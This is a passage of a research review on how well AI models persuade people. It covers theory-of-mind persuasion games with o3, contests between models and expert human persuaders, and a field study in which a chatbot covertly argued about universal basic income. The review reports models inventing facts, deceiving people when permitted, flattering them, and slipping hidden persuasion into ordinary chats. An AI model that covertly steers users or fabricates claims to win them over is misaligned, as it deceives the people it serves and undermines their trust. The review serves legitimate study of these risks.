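The samples are small because the researchers dropped every game in which the counterpart's first choice did not fit that counterpart's values. That removed 182 of 413 games in the second experiment and 224 of 422 in the third. The 94 per cent comes from the 18 games that remained out of 83. When the researchers put the dropped games back, o3 still did better than people at persuading counterparts who acted on their own views, whether those views were shown or hidden. However, the difference between o3's results with the views shown and with them hidden was no longer significant. It is fairly safe to conclude that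 o3 was the better persuader here, but much less certain that seeing people's views more than doubled its success.

### Questions and disclosures

The researchers counted how many facts persuaders disclosed and how often they appealed to the counterpart's mental states, meaning they asked what the counterpart knew or valued. The table gives averages per game.

| Counterpart | Persuader | Appeals, shown | Appeals, hidden | Disclosures, shown | Disclosures, hidden |
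|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | People | 3.4 | 6.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Program | o3 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| People playing a role | People | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| People playing a role | o3 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| People with their own views | People | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| People with their own views | o3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

People trying to persuade the program asked nearly twice as many questions when they couldn't see what it knew and wanted. o3 also asked somewhat more, but it disclosed more too, even though it had less information about which facts were safe to disclose. With people in the counterpart's role, o3 asked five times as often when it could already see the answers as when it couldn't. A persuader that planned around what it needed to find out would ask more when the answers were hidden.

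Human persuaders also asked few questions once they were talking to people. They won 34 and 37 per cent of their hidden games, but seldom through the careful questioning that the program had required.

### Whether o3 persuaded people without modelling them

Moore and colleagues conclude that persuading someone and planning around their state of mind are separate abilities, and that o3 is good at the first but shows no sign of the second. As part of their evidence, they reanalysed the conversations with people to work out what the rational program would have chosen given the same facts. In the hidden condition of the role-playing experiment, the program would have sided with o3 in 2 per cent of games, whereas people sided with it in 51 per cent. For human persuaders, the figures were 2 and 34 per cent. Both o3 and the human persuaders therefore often won without finding the right combination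 of facts.

The program's rule for ties accounts for some of this difference. In the school lunch example, the news that A raises student choice brings A level with C, and the program stays with C. A person who has been told to listen to the other player, and who sees that A is no worse for them, may agree to A, which halves what the persuader has to do. In the role-playing experiment, 20 per cent of counterparts chose differently from the program but equally well on the facts they had, and another 19 per cent made a choice that was in fact better for them. None did worse than the program would have. These people were sensibly accommodating the other player rather than falling for rhetoric.

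People also volunteer information. One person in the third experiment said that ocean health mattered most to them, and o3 immediately rebuilt its case around reefs and marine life. o3 already had their survey answers, since this was the shown condition, but a remark like that would make a question unnecessary in the hidden condition too. The researchers reply that if o3 had used such remarks to choose its facts well, those facts would also have persuaded the program. This argument is reasonable but weaker than it looks, because the program is persuaded only by enough information to break a tie, and a person may be persuaded by less.

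Another possibility is that o3 persuaded people with made-up claims. It had been told only whether each proposal would raise, lower or leave alone each attribute. Yet it told one counterpart that extra lunch options would add 15 to 20 per cent to food waste, and another that 2 per cent of an energy project's revenue would pay for restoring kelp beds and coral. The program ignores such claims because they are not among its nine facts, but a person has no way of knowing they are invented and can be persuaded by them as well as by true ones, as with the imaginary vans in the wildfire experiment.

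The researchers' statistics give little support to their suggestion that o3 won by flooding people with information. Among persuaders of the same type, those who disclosed more facts were no more successful, and in the role-playing experiment, longer messages were associated with less success.

The experiments show that o3 can persuade people without asking them much, but not that it ignores what they say. Moore and colleagues divide the task into getting information about the counterpart and working out which facts would then change their choice. o3's 65 per cent against the program in the shown condition is good evidence that it can work out which facts to use. Cooperative people volunteer much of the information it needs. Getting that information may also matter less than one would expect, as experiments on political persuasion have found only small gains from personalising messages.

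To separate these explanations, researchers could have people play the counterpart under the same rules as the program: answer questions honestly, volunteer nothing, and break ties in favour of their first choice. If o3 still won half its hidden games, the most likely reason would be rhetoric or invention.

### Whether the program is too unlike people

The program gives no reasons for its objections, and it answers any message that contains neither a fact nor a question with the same stock sentences about being perfectly rational. A persuader that has learned from ordinary conversation might expect a reason. Moore and colleagues accept that this mismatch could put o3 at a disadvantage. They also accept that o3's failure might come from weak planning over several steps or from losing track of who knows what, rather than from lacking a causal understanding of minds.

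GPT-4o, which read the messages for the program, also made mistakes. In a check of 74 messages from the three experiments, it missed 8 of the 34 that a human rater judged to contain a disclosure and 3 of the 17 judged to contain an appeal. If it missed a question, the persuader got no answer.

These objections are weaker because people faced the same program and received the same stock replies, and they responded by asking more questions. In one way the program is also unusually easy to deal with, since it answers any direct question truthfully and never takes offence. Marta might refuse to tell the nurse what she cares about, and Jun would change the subject. A persuader that doesn't question even this program is unlikely to learn much from Jun, unless Jun happens to let something slip.

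### Whether better instructions would fix it

The 2025 study tested four changes to the hidden game, with 20 games for each model and version. One told the models they were dealing with an automated system and removed words such as "think" and "believe". Another hinted that they could ask about the other player's preferences. Neither change made the models succeed more often, although both led o1-preview to ask more often.

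Two stronger changes helped o1-preview. When the prompt included an example of a perfectly played game, its success rate rose from about 20 to 60 per cent. It won 80 per cent of games when it had to pick its moves from a menu, as many as when it was shown what the other player knew and liked. The menu's options included asking about the other player's knowledge or preferences and disclosing a fact. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, improved only with the menu. Models without this kind of reasoning asked more questions but won no more games, so they evidently could not use the answers.

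The instructions therefore explain much of o1-preview's failure. It could plan around the answers once prompted to collect them, but it did not tend to seek them on its own. However, the menu also meant that GPT-4o no longer had to interpret the messages, so part of the gain could come from fewer misunderstandings. People needed neither a menu nor an example. The 2026 study did not report these variants for o3, which asked more than four questions a game and still failed. For o3, the timing of the questions and the large number of early disclosures may be the larger problem.

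### Newer models

o3 is well behind the leading models of late 2026. Later ones have improved at several of the skills that MindGames combines.

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested 28 models in a game where characters move objects between containers while others are out of the room. The model can ask or tell a character what a container holds, or pass. Asking or telling loses half a point, and a correct answer from the model's team gains one. When they had to act without writing out their reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. Newer models matched people at judging what a teammate knew, but failed to notice when they needed to ask because their own information might be out of date. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect at all of it.

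Reasoning helped models most when the right move was to say nothing. Without it, they tended to tell a character the answer even if the character already knew it or was on the other team. A persuader must likewise hold back facts about proposal B that would help the wrong side. But Ackerman's game lists asking as one of three possible moves, much like the menu that improved o1-preview's performance, and each scene's description contains everything needed to work out who knows what.

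*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) has a similar limit, because the characters in its test go wherever the model sends them and have no wishes for it to discover. The model has to give them true or false beliefs by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms, without talking to them. For example, it can send a character out before moving a clock from the cupboard, so that the character believes the clock is still there. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 per cent of the tasks and was the only one of six models to do better than people.

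Models do less well in tests where they have to draw information out of someone. *Beyond expert users* (2026) tested models as shopping assistants. The models asked questions, but none recovered more than 54 per cent of what the user wanted, even when it used every turn available. In a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked users to confirm preferences they had already stated clearly.

Models can be trained to ask questions, but training them to use the answers seems to be harder. The persuader trained in PersuArena opened most of its conversations by asking about the counterpart's concerns. In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) trained models to answer questions that lacked a necessary detail. The models quickly learned when to ask for the detail, but their final answers were often still wrong after they received it.

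## Conversations with real people who disagree

In MindGames, o3 often persuaded people without first finding out what they wanted. Politics is a harder test, because many people already hold a view and have reasons for it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people.

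### Models against expert persuaders

In three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted six exchanges and 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell people whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. The table shows how far each kind of persuader shifted people's ratings compared with that group.

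| Persuader | Who they were | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 people from an online research site | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people, typically with about 10,000 past conversations | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 of the best performers among 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
| Champion debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition | 8.3 |
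| Champion debaters after coaching | 43 of the same debaters | 9.7 |
| Language models | Several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 13 |

The debaters chose the ten proposals themselves, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even so, none of the 275 people who acted as persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the models' average.

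The models' lead was largest with people who disagreed. Among those who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders. This may be partly because people who already agree can't become much more favourable.

These results show that models can persuade people who disagree, but not that they do it by adapting. The researchers told every model to use the same strategy of providing information with everyone. A model could still choose facts that answered an objection, but it had no instruction to try another strategy if the facts didn't persuade someone.

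### Coaching and speed limits

The researchers then let the debaters learn from the models that had beaten them. In two four-hour sessions, the debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person. They could also pick any moment in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written there.

Afterwards, the debaters wrote messages that were 19 per cent longer and made 54 per cent more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by one point, which could be chance. The models' lead over them shrank from 6.0 points in the first experiment to 4.1 in the second.

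Limiting the models to roughly the coached debaters' message length and speed worked better. The models normally wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. With these limits, the models did no better than the debaters, and their factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

The test suggests that the models won mainly by saying more. If they had been better than the debaters at working out what each person needed to hear, they should have kept some of their lead under a limit of about 50 words. But the limit also leaves less room to answer an objection properly, so the test isn't conclusive.

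The number of claims also predicted success among the human persuaders. Across 13 groups of people and models, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. That figure comes from only 13 averages, though, and persuaders who make more claims may differ in other ways. In MindGames, by contrast, persuaders who disclosed more facts were no more successful.

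In 71 per cent of their conversations, the human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones based mainly on facts. This agrees with the canvassing experiment in which good listening did not make a persuasive story more effective.

GPT-4, an older model, had similar strengths and weaknesses. According to UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), it wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader and offered practical help, such as naming vegan brands. Human persuaders were better at asking questions to learn about the other person.

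Most of the effect in the expert experiments had faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

### Real donations

The fourth experiment measured real donations. Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After the conversation, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

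Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. Most of Claude's lead came from larger gifts, as the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers. An empty promise like Jun's would not have counted, because the researchers counted only money given.

Claude again used a single strategy, explaining in concrete terms what a donation would achieve. A pound is also a small sum to give away. When the researchers offered people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people gave.

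### Facts, personalisation and accuracy

A larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), had already tested what makes models persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain, and randomly gave the models one of eight instructions on how to persuade.

Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted agreement by 8.3 points, while those told to provide facts and evidence shifted it by 10.6. Deep canvassing and moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, both did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive. The models may have been bad at using them, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the techniques work for human canvassers.

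Personalisation added only 0.4 points. The researchers tried giving models the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and training them on details such as age and political party. Models without a profile could still read and respond to everything the person wrote, so this did not test adaptation.

Some people read a 200-word message from a model instead of having a conversation with it. GPT-4o's message moved them by 6.1 points, and its conversations moved people by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved people by 6.9 points, and conversations added 3.6. A message that could not respond to anyone therefore had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation, and some of the remaining third may have come from having more time to make arguments rather than from adapting to the person.

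The researchers also trained a scoring model to predict how much a reply would change the person's mind, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest score. With two Llama models, this added 2.3 points to an effect of 7.3. Training the same models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added almost nothing.

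Extra information explains only part of that gain. The chosen replies contained about 1.15 more factual claims per conversation, and the researchers estimate that each extra claim is associated with about 0.3 points of persuasion, which would account for roughly 0.35 of the 2.3 points. The rest could come from choosing replies that suited the person, which would be adaptation, or replies that would have persuaded anyone. Testing a scoring model without access to the person's messages would help separate the two.

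Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would shift agreement by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed, but that 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

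The false claims do not seem to persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but persuaded people no better. More likely, models make false claims because they have to produce many facts and run short of true ones.

People have trouble noticing when a persuader makes false claims. In the expert experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied. A nurse who gave Owen many statistics about flu might persuade him even if a third of them were wrong.

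### How beliefs move during a conversation

PersuasionTrace, the platform from *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, tracks people's beliefs during a conversation to show when they change their minds. GPT-5 always argued against the person's initial view. Although its instructions limited it to 300 characters per message, it persuaded people significantly more than control conversations did, but the control group had only nine people.

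The researchers looked closely at 84 people who discussed whether social media are making people stupid. A clustering program divided them into two groups. The 44 people in one group ended about 4 points closer to GPT-5's position on a 100-point scale. The 40 in the other moved by about 44 points, mostly early on, and then drifted part of the way back. The researchers had told the program to find two groups, so people may not fall so neatly into two types.

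They also had a model score GPT-5's messages for reasoning, emotional appeals, and attempts to build credibility. In 32 conversations on various topics, people were persuaded less when GPT-5 tried harder to build its credibility. The same was true in 750 debates from an earlier study. Neither reasoning nor emotional appeals were clearly linked to persuasion in either set.

Among the 84 people who discussed social media, however, those who received more emotional messages were more likely to be in the group whose views moved a lot. As with guilt in the donation conversations, the results do not show which strategy would work on whom, because GPT-5 may have used emotion with people who were already warming to it and emphasized its credibility with people who doubted it.

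People who began by agreeing more strongly with the claim about social media were more likely to move a lot, perhaps because someone who starts at 95 can fall much further than someone who starts at 55. Most of the 84 people started well above the middle of the scale, so GPT-5 was usually arguing the same side of a single topic. Because GPT-5 disagreed with everyone, the study can't show how opposition itself changes the course of a conversation.

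### A simulated counterpart with explicit beliefs

The same researchers used a Bayesian network to build a simulated counterpart that updates its beliefs by fixed rules. The network is a set of linked beliefs, each with a probability that affects the others. For example, someone who believes that short videos reduce attention spans is more likely to accept the claim about social media.

When a message arrives, a language model splits it into separate arguments. For each one, it estimates how far the argument supports the persuader's side (p, from 0 to 1) and how relevant it is to each belief (r, also from 0 to 1). The argument also has a strength, φ, which depends on its style, because some simulated counterparts respond to logic and others to emotion or authority. A program then calculates:

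f = (φ / 3) × r

u = 2 × (p − 0.5)

new odds of the belief = old odds × (1 + f × u)

If an argument counts against the persuader's side, u is negative, and the program divides the odds by 1 + f × |u| instead.

Suppose the persuader says that short videos ruin people's concentration, and this argument has a φ of 2, an r of 0.75 and a p of 0.9. Then f is 0.5, u is 0.8, and the odds are multiplied by 1.4. If the counterpart's probability that short videos reduce attention spans was 50 per cent, it rises to 58 per cent. Suppose also that the counterpart would have an 80 per cent chance of accepting the main claim if it held this belief and a 30 per cent chance if it did not. Its overall chance of accepting the claim then rises from 55 to 59 per cent. Finally, a language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

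The researchers compared this with ordinary simulated counterparts, which follow no such rules. A persuader that only repeated that the claim was true, or that it was false, moved the ordinary counterparts more than GPT-5's real arguments did. In a discussion of internet censorship, one counterpart shifted by 89 points after the persuader kept repeating the same sentence, though GPT-5 had hardly moved it.

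When the researchers ranked six persuaders, the one that repeated itself came first or second with the ordinary counterparts and last with the Bayesian one. A model trained against the ordinary counterparts could learn to repeat itself, which would probably make someone like Marta angrier.

A model judge scored the Bayesian counterpart 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for an ordinary counterpart. In a stricter test, which compared simulated beliefs with those of people who started with similar views, the Bayesian counterpart was only slightly more accurate than the others. It also cannot represent lost trust or a threat to someone's identity, so it would not react to pressure as Marta does.

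### The moment of persuasion

Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, looked for the moment of persuasion in finished conversations. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that take as input the numbers a language model produces internally as it processes text. They trained one probe on about 200 invented conversations to recognise whether someone had been persuaded, then applied it to real and simulated conversations.

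In the PersuasionForGood conversations, which averaged 20 turns, the probe was best at telling donors from non-donors around turns 8 to 12, when people tended to say whether they would give, before moving on to practical details and goodbyes. In conversations written by GPT models, the probe did best in the last turn or two. The simulated counterparts typically stayed sceptical until then before giving in.

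The probe shows where the text reveals the outcome, which may be after the person decided. It also makes mistakes, such as classifying "Have a nice day!" as a sign of persuasion. Because most of the conversations were successes, the researchers added failed ones written by GPT-4.1, so the data were not purely human.

Still, the difference suggests a risk in training persuaders on simulated conversations. If the counterpart always gives in at the end, training does little to teach a model to detect an earlier yes or no. In one real conversation, the probe's estimate dropped sharply when the person wrote, "I choose my own charities independently." That would be a good moment to change strategy or stop asking.

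### People argue back less with an AI

Models may also have an advantage because people resist them less. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which an AI tried to change people's minds while presenting itself as either an AI or a person. When people thought they were talking to an AI, they disagreed less openly, used "but" and "however" less often, and gave fewer reasons for their own view.

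Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind and don't expect to change an AI's, so they see little point in arguing. This makes them easier to persuade, because people who argue back remind themselves of their reasons and strengthen their original opinion.

The experiments tested this explanation in three ways. When Tomaino and Jung told people that the AI could change its mind, people argued more and the AI's advantage shrank. The same happened when the researchers asked people to try to persuade their partner. When people received a message they could not answer, the AI lost its advantage over a supposed human.

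The researchers in the expert experiments did not tell people what they were talking to, but people can often guess, which could affect how we read the results. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) introduced GPT-5 only as "an advisor", and 94 per cent of participants recognised it as an AI.

Slowing the models down in the expert experiments also made them seem 7.5 points more human on a 100-point scale. If people argue more with a partner who seems human, the slower models may have lost some of their advantage because they met more resistance, not only because they made fewer claims. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the related possibility that the models' long, fast messages gave people less opportunity to argue back. But they point out that opinions people adopt without much thought usually fade sooner, and the models'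 effects lasted at least as well as the human persuaders'.

Tomaino's results also suggest a drawback to adaptation. A model that shows it has considered an objection may seem open to persuasion, which may encourage people to keep arguing. For example, if an AI told Marta that she had made a fair point, she might raise another objection.

### Different tactics for people who disagree

Jones and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence that models change tactics when a real person disagrees. Participants chose between two answers to questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed some of the questions with an advisor. The researchers assigned the advisor an answer to defend, which only sometimes matched the participant's. The advisor was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth.

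With people who disagreed, the models used more mathematics, cited more authorities, and more often acknowledged the person's view before arguing against it. With people who agreed, the models used more flattery and personal conversation. The models therefore come close to passing the first test of adaptation, which is whether the persuader behaves differently when it meets resistance.

It is less clear that these changes helped. Among people who disagreed, the model was less likely to succeed in conversations where it cited authorities. Its odds of success were about 2.5 times as high when it flattered the person in its first message, even after the researchers controlled for how the person had opened the conversation. So the models used less flattery with the people on whom it seemed to work. These are correlations, and flattery is clearly not essential, since GPT-5 flattered people far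 less often than GPT-4.5 did and people still ended up choosing its answer in 83 per cent of its conversations.

People who were more confident in a correct answer were somewhat harder to persuade of a falsehood. The researchers estimate that models could talk 82 per cent of people out of a correct answer they were 50 per cent confident in, and 60 per cent of people out of one they were 90 per cent confident in. Knowing more about physics, logic or probability did not make people harder to persuade.

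### Conceding when the claim is false

When models had to defend a false answer, they conceded in 11.0 per cent of conversations with people who initially disagreed and 2.6 per cent with people who agreed. When people initially disagreed, models persuaded them 71 per cent of the time if they held firm and only 8 per cent if they conceded.

Each question had only two answers, so anyone who disagreed with the false one had chosen the right one. When the model defended the true answer, it conceded in only one of 1,467 conversations. A model that simply gave in to pressure would have conceded much more often in those conversations too.

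These concessions don't show that the models were honest, however. The researchers had given the models permission to deceive people, and models defending a false answer made false statements in 94 per cent of conversations. Nearly half of all concessions came from one question, about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day for ten days. The model had to argue that the starter reaches half its final size on day 5. The right answer is day 9, and on day 5 it is only a thirty-second of its final size. The model seems to have conceded mainly when the arithmetic left it with no sensible argument.

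Concessions also became more common as a session went on. In conversations about false answers, they rose from 1.9 per cent in the first conversation to 13.3 per cent in the fifth. The researchers suggest that models follow instructions less well as the text they process gets longer. The model always disagreed with the person in the last conversation, so part of the gap between 11.0 and 2.6 per cent may be due to that conversation coming last.

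Some concessions do look like honesty. In 14 of the 119 conversations where a model conceded, it corrected someone who already agreed with the false answer, even though it had already succeeded and was under no pressure. About a fifth of the concessions came in the model's first message, before the person could pressure it with repeated objections.

Whatever the cause, the concession helped the other person, who kept or learned the right answer. A test that scores only persuasion would count it as a failure, and a model trained on that score would learn to stop conceding. A counsellor whose client wants to drink less should stick to that goal, but an adviser who is wrong should concede.

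Newer models may already be less likely to concede. GPT-5 conceded in none of its 702 conversations, though it made false statements in 96 per cent of those where it had to defend a false answer. The researchers had removed the questions that produced the most concessions, but on the remaining questions GPT-4.5 had still conceded in 4.6 per cent of conversations about false answers. Human persuaders conceded in 6.4 per cent of theirs.

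Models can also become more insistent during ordinary work. The business school MIT Sloan reports on a study of Boston Consulting Group consultants who tried to check a model's suggestions for a business case. The model defended its answer more strongly the harder they challenged it. That would help if the answer was right, but if a model does this with every answer, people will find it difficult to tell which ones are wrong.

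## A field test with people who had not asked to be persuaded

Everyone in the political experiments had agreed to a conversation, and the researchers paid them for it. Outside a study, Owen would probably never have started one, and Jun would have made an excuse to leave.

Many study designs lose people like Owen and Jun before the results come in. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) recruited people from a paid survey site, assigned each person one of two political topics, and ended the conversation with the chatbot after 500 seconds. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) required participants to choose an issue that mattered to them, which Owen might not have, and write at least 100 characters about it. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) screened out people with weak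 political leanings and later dropped anyone who sent the chatbot no messages or switched browser tabs more than twice, as Jun might.

These rules make sense for measuring how a conversation affects people, but they can't show how many people would have had the conversation if nobody had arranged it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary use.

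### Eight weeks with a chatbot

The researchers built a chatbot service that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 unless users switched to Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up. After about four weeks of use, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of the active users into three groups.

For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Another 1,106 people used the chatbot without this instruction, as did the remaining 632. In the final survey, those 632 had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

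The hidden instruction applied only when a conversation already touched on a topic such as jobs, money or taxes. The chatbot could then make its case at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, as "a natural continuation, not a lecture". The researchers paid people $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, but let them choose the subjects.

Velez and colleagues chose UBI partly because few Americans have firm views on it, which should have made persuasion easier. They asked one question about it each week and three in the final survey, held between 27 September and 1 October 2026. People answered those three before and after the survey conversation. The table shows how far each approach moved people towards the side the chatbot argued, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

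| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift on the five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift on a yes/no version of one question | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (17 to 25) |
| When people answered | Before the survey conversation | Straight after the conversation |

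The open conversation would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 64th, and the hidden persuasion to about the 51st. The second shift is uncertain because it was statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which the researchers had planned in advance, and none of the seven weekly surveys detected an effect.

The comparison also favours the open conversation because people answered the questions as soon as it ended, while someone in the hidden group might have read the chatbot's last remark about UBI weeks before answering. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the effect in the hidden group was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 would have lasted.

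### How much persuasion people received

The chatbot mentioned UBI in only about 3.4 per cent of the hidden group's conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never saw a mention. People the chatbot was supposed to persuade in favour of UBI averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned the policy, compared with 1.8 for those it was supposed to persuade against it. Arguments against UBI were harder to fit in naturally, and the chatbot often began them by acknowledging UBI's benefits.

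After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention, so the researchers added an economics story to every user's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page. They estimate that without these changes, reaching the final share of people would have taken 11 more weeks.

The chatbot would have had even fewer chances with other political subjects. Abortion came up in 0.04 per cent of conversations and immigration in 0.3 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for economic problems and 4.5 per cent for everyday questions about money and work.

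However, the shortage was due mainly to the chatbot's restraint rather than to the users. A program searched for messages that might lead the chatbot to raise UBI and found such openings in about 18 conversations per person, but the chatbot mentioned UBI in only 11 per cent of those conversations. Some of these openings may have been poor, but a less restrained chatbot could clearly have raised the subject more often.

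### Why it had so little effect

Low exposure explains part of the result. Among people who completed the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only those people, its effect on them was:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

If the people who heard the case had moved as far as people in the open conversation, the average for the whole group would have been about 0.18. So in the tenfold gap between the two approaches, a factor of about two comes from people who never heard the case, and a factor of about five comes from the case having less effect on those who did.

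People may also have steered away from the remarks. If the remarks had put them off, they might have stopped asking about money or used the chatbot less. Neither happened to a detectable degree, as the numbers of openings and messages were about the same with and without the hidden instruction. But someone like Jun could also ignore a passing sentence about UBI and carry on with a question about rent, without having to change the subject. Velez and colleagues do not report how often people did this.

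The people most likely to avoid such a chatbot also stayed out of the experiment. Fewer than one in a thousand people invited signed up, and participants were more politically engaged than the average voter.

Both models were persuasive when people had to discuss UBI. In an earlier test with 1,000 people, a single conversation moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. The hidden chatbot seems to have failed because its remarks were brief, not because its arguments were poor. In conversations where it raised UBI, the sentences naming UBI totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

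More remarks did not make the chatbot more persuasive either. The researchers used people's conversations from before the experiment to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings. The third of people with the most predicted openings then averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. Both averages are low, so the result is only weak evidence of what ten or twenty such conversations would do.

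Some of the effect may have faded before the survey. Among people who had an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before they answered, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations, or about 0.14 after the same adjustment for exposure, which is still only two fifths of the effect of the open conversation. This comparison is also not randomised, because people's own use of the chatbot determined who was in it.

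A pilot on the same platform suggests that a hidden instruction can change opinions when people actually discuss the subject. The researchers paid people to talk to the chatbot about social media. For half of them, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue that social media are good for mental health, and for the rest it gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect was 0.10 three weeks later, and after nine weeks it was too small to distinguish from zero.

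The pilot instruction also required the chatbot to briefly acknowledge any harm someone mentioned and then return to the benefits. The UBI instruction did not cover objections, so the main experiment tested well-timed remarks and provides almost no evidence on whether a chatbot that adapted to objections would have done better.

### What people noticed

People in the hidden group were slightly more likely to think that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, by 0.12 and 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Their trust in it did not detectably change.

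Velez and colleagues argue that a company that tried this could lose customers. Their evidence is mostly what people said they would do. Actual use did not fall, but people were paid for ten conversations a week, which could have kept them using a chatbot they had begun to dislike.

Arguing more forcefully would probably annoy people more. The researchers took 437 messages that the hidden chatbot had answered with a mention of UBI, and generated a new reply to each using the openly persuasive instruction. A program trained to predict which replies people prefer scored the hidden chatbot's reply higher in 67 per cent of pairs, and in 80 per cent of those where the new reply also mentioned UBI.

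Persuasion can still work when people notice it. People rated the open conversation as far more biased than the chat about autumn, yet it changed their views much more than the hidden remarks did. Velez and colleagues cite other research in which models became less persuasive when people saw them as politically biased. In Tomaino's experiments, by contrast, people argued less with an AI that they thought would never change its mind. Someone who distrusts a chatbot's motives may respond differently from someone who merely thinks it is stubborn, and outside a survey, either can end the conversation.

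### Whether survey experiments overstate the risk

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that persuasive chatbots pose to democracies. Their results support this for a chatbot that slips in an occasional remark. Such remarks would probably have even less effect on a subject that people feel strongly about.

A company could go further than this experiment did by training a model specifically to persuade, having it raise a subject at more of the available openings, or steering which sources it cites. The researchers acknowledge most of this, but reply that users and outside auditors could detect heavier persuasion more easily. They also accept that a small effect could matter in a close election, although they estimate an effect of one percentage point and the true effect could easily be zero.

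The limit on exposure matters less when people raise the subject themselves. Only 0.7 per cent of conversations on the platform were about the 2026 midterm elections, but people often ask chatbots what to do about money. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) reports a survey experiment with about 4,000 Americans, some of whom talked with an AI for up to five minutes about inflation and their own finances. Most of them asked about their household budget, and the AI generally advised them to cut back. The advice changed how their inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but hardly changed their understanding of inflation.

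The researchers had arranged these conversations too, but people wanted the content. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to persuade someone is to find an action that is in their interest and show them why. An AI that was very good at finding actions that benefited both the user and its owner could be highly persuasive without deceiving anyone. It would also get attention more easily, because people would have a reason to listen.

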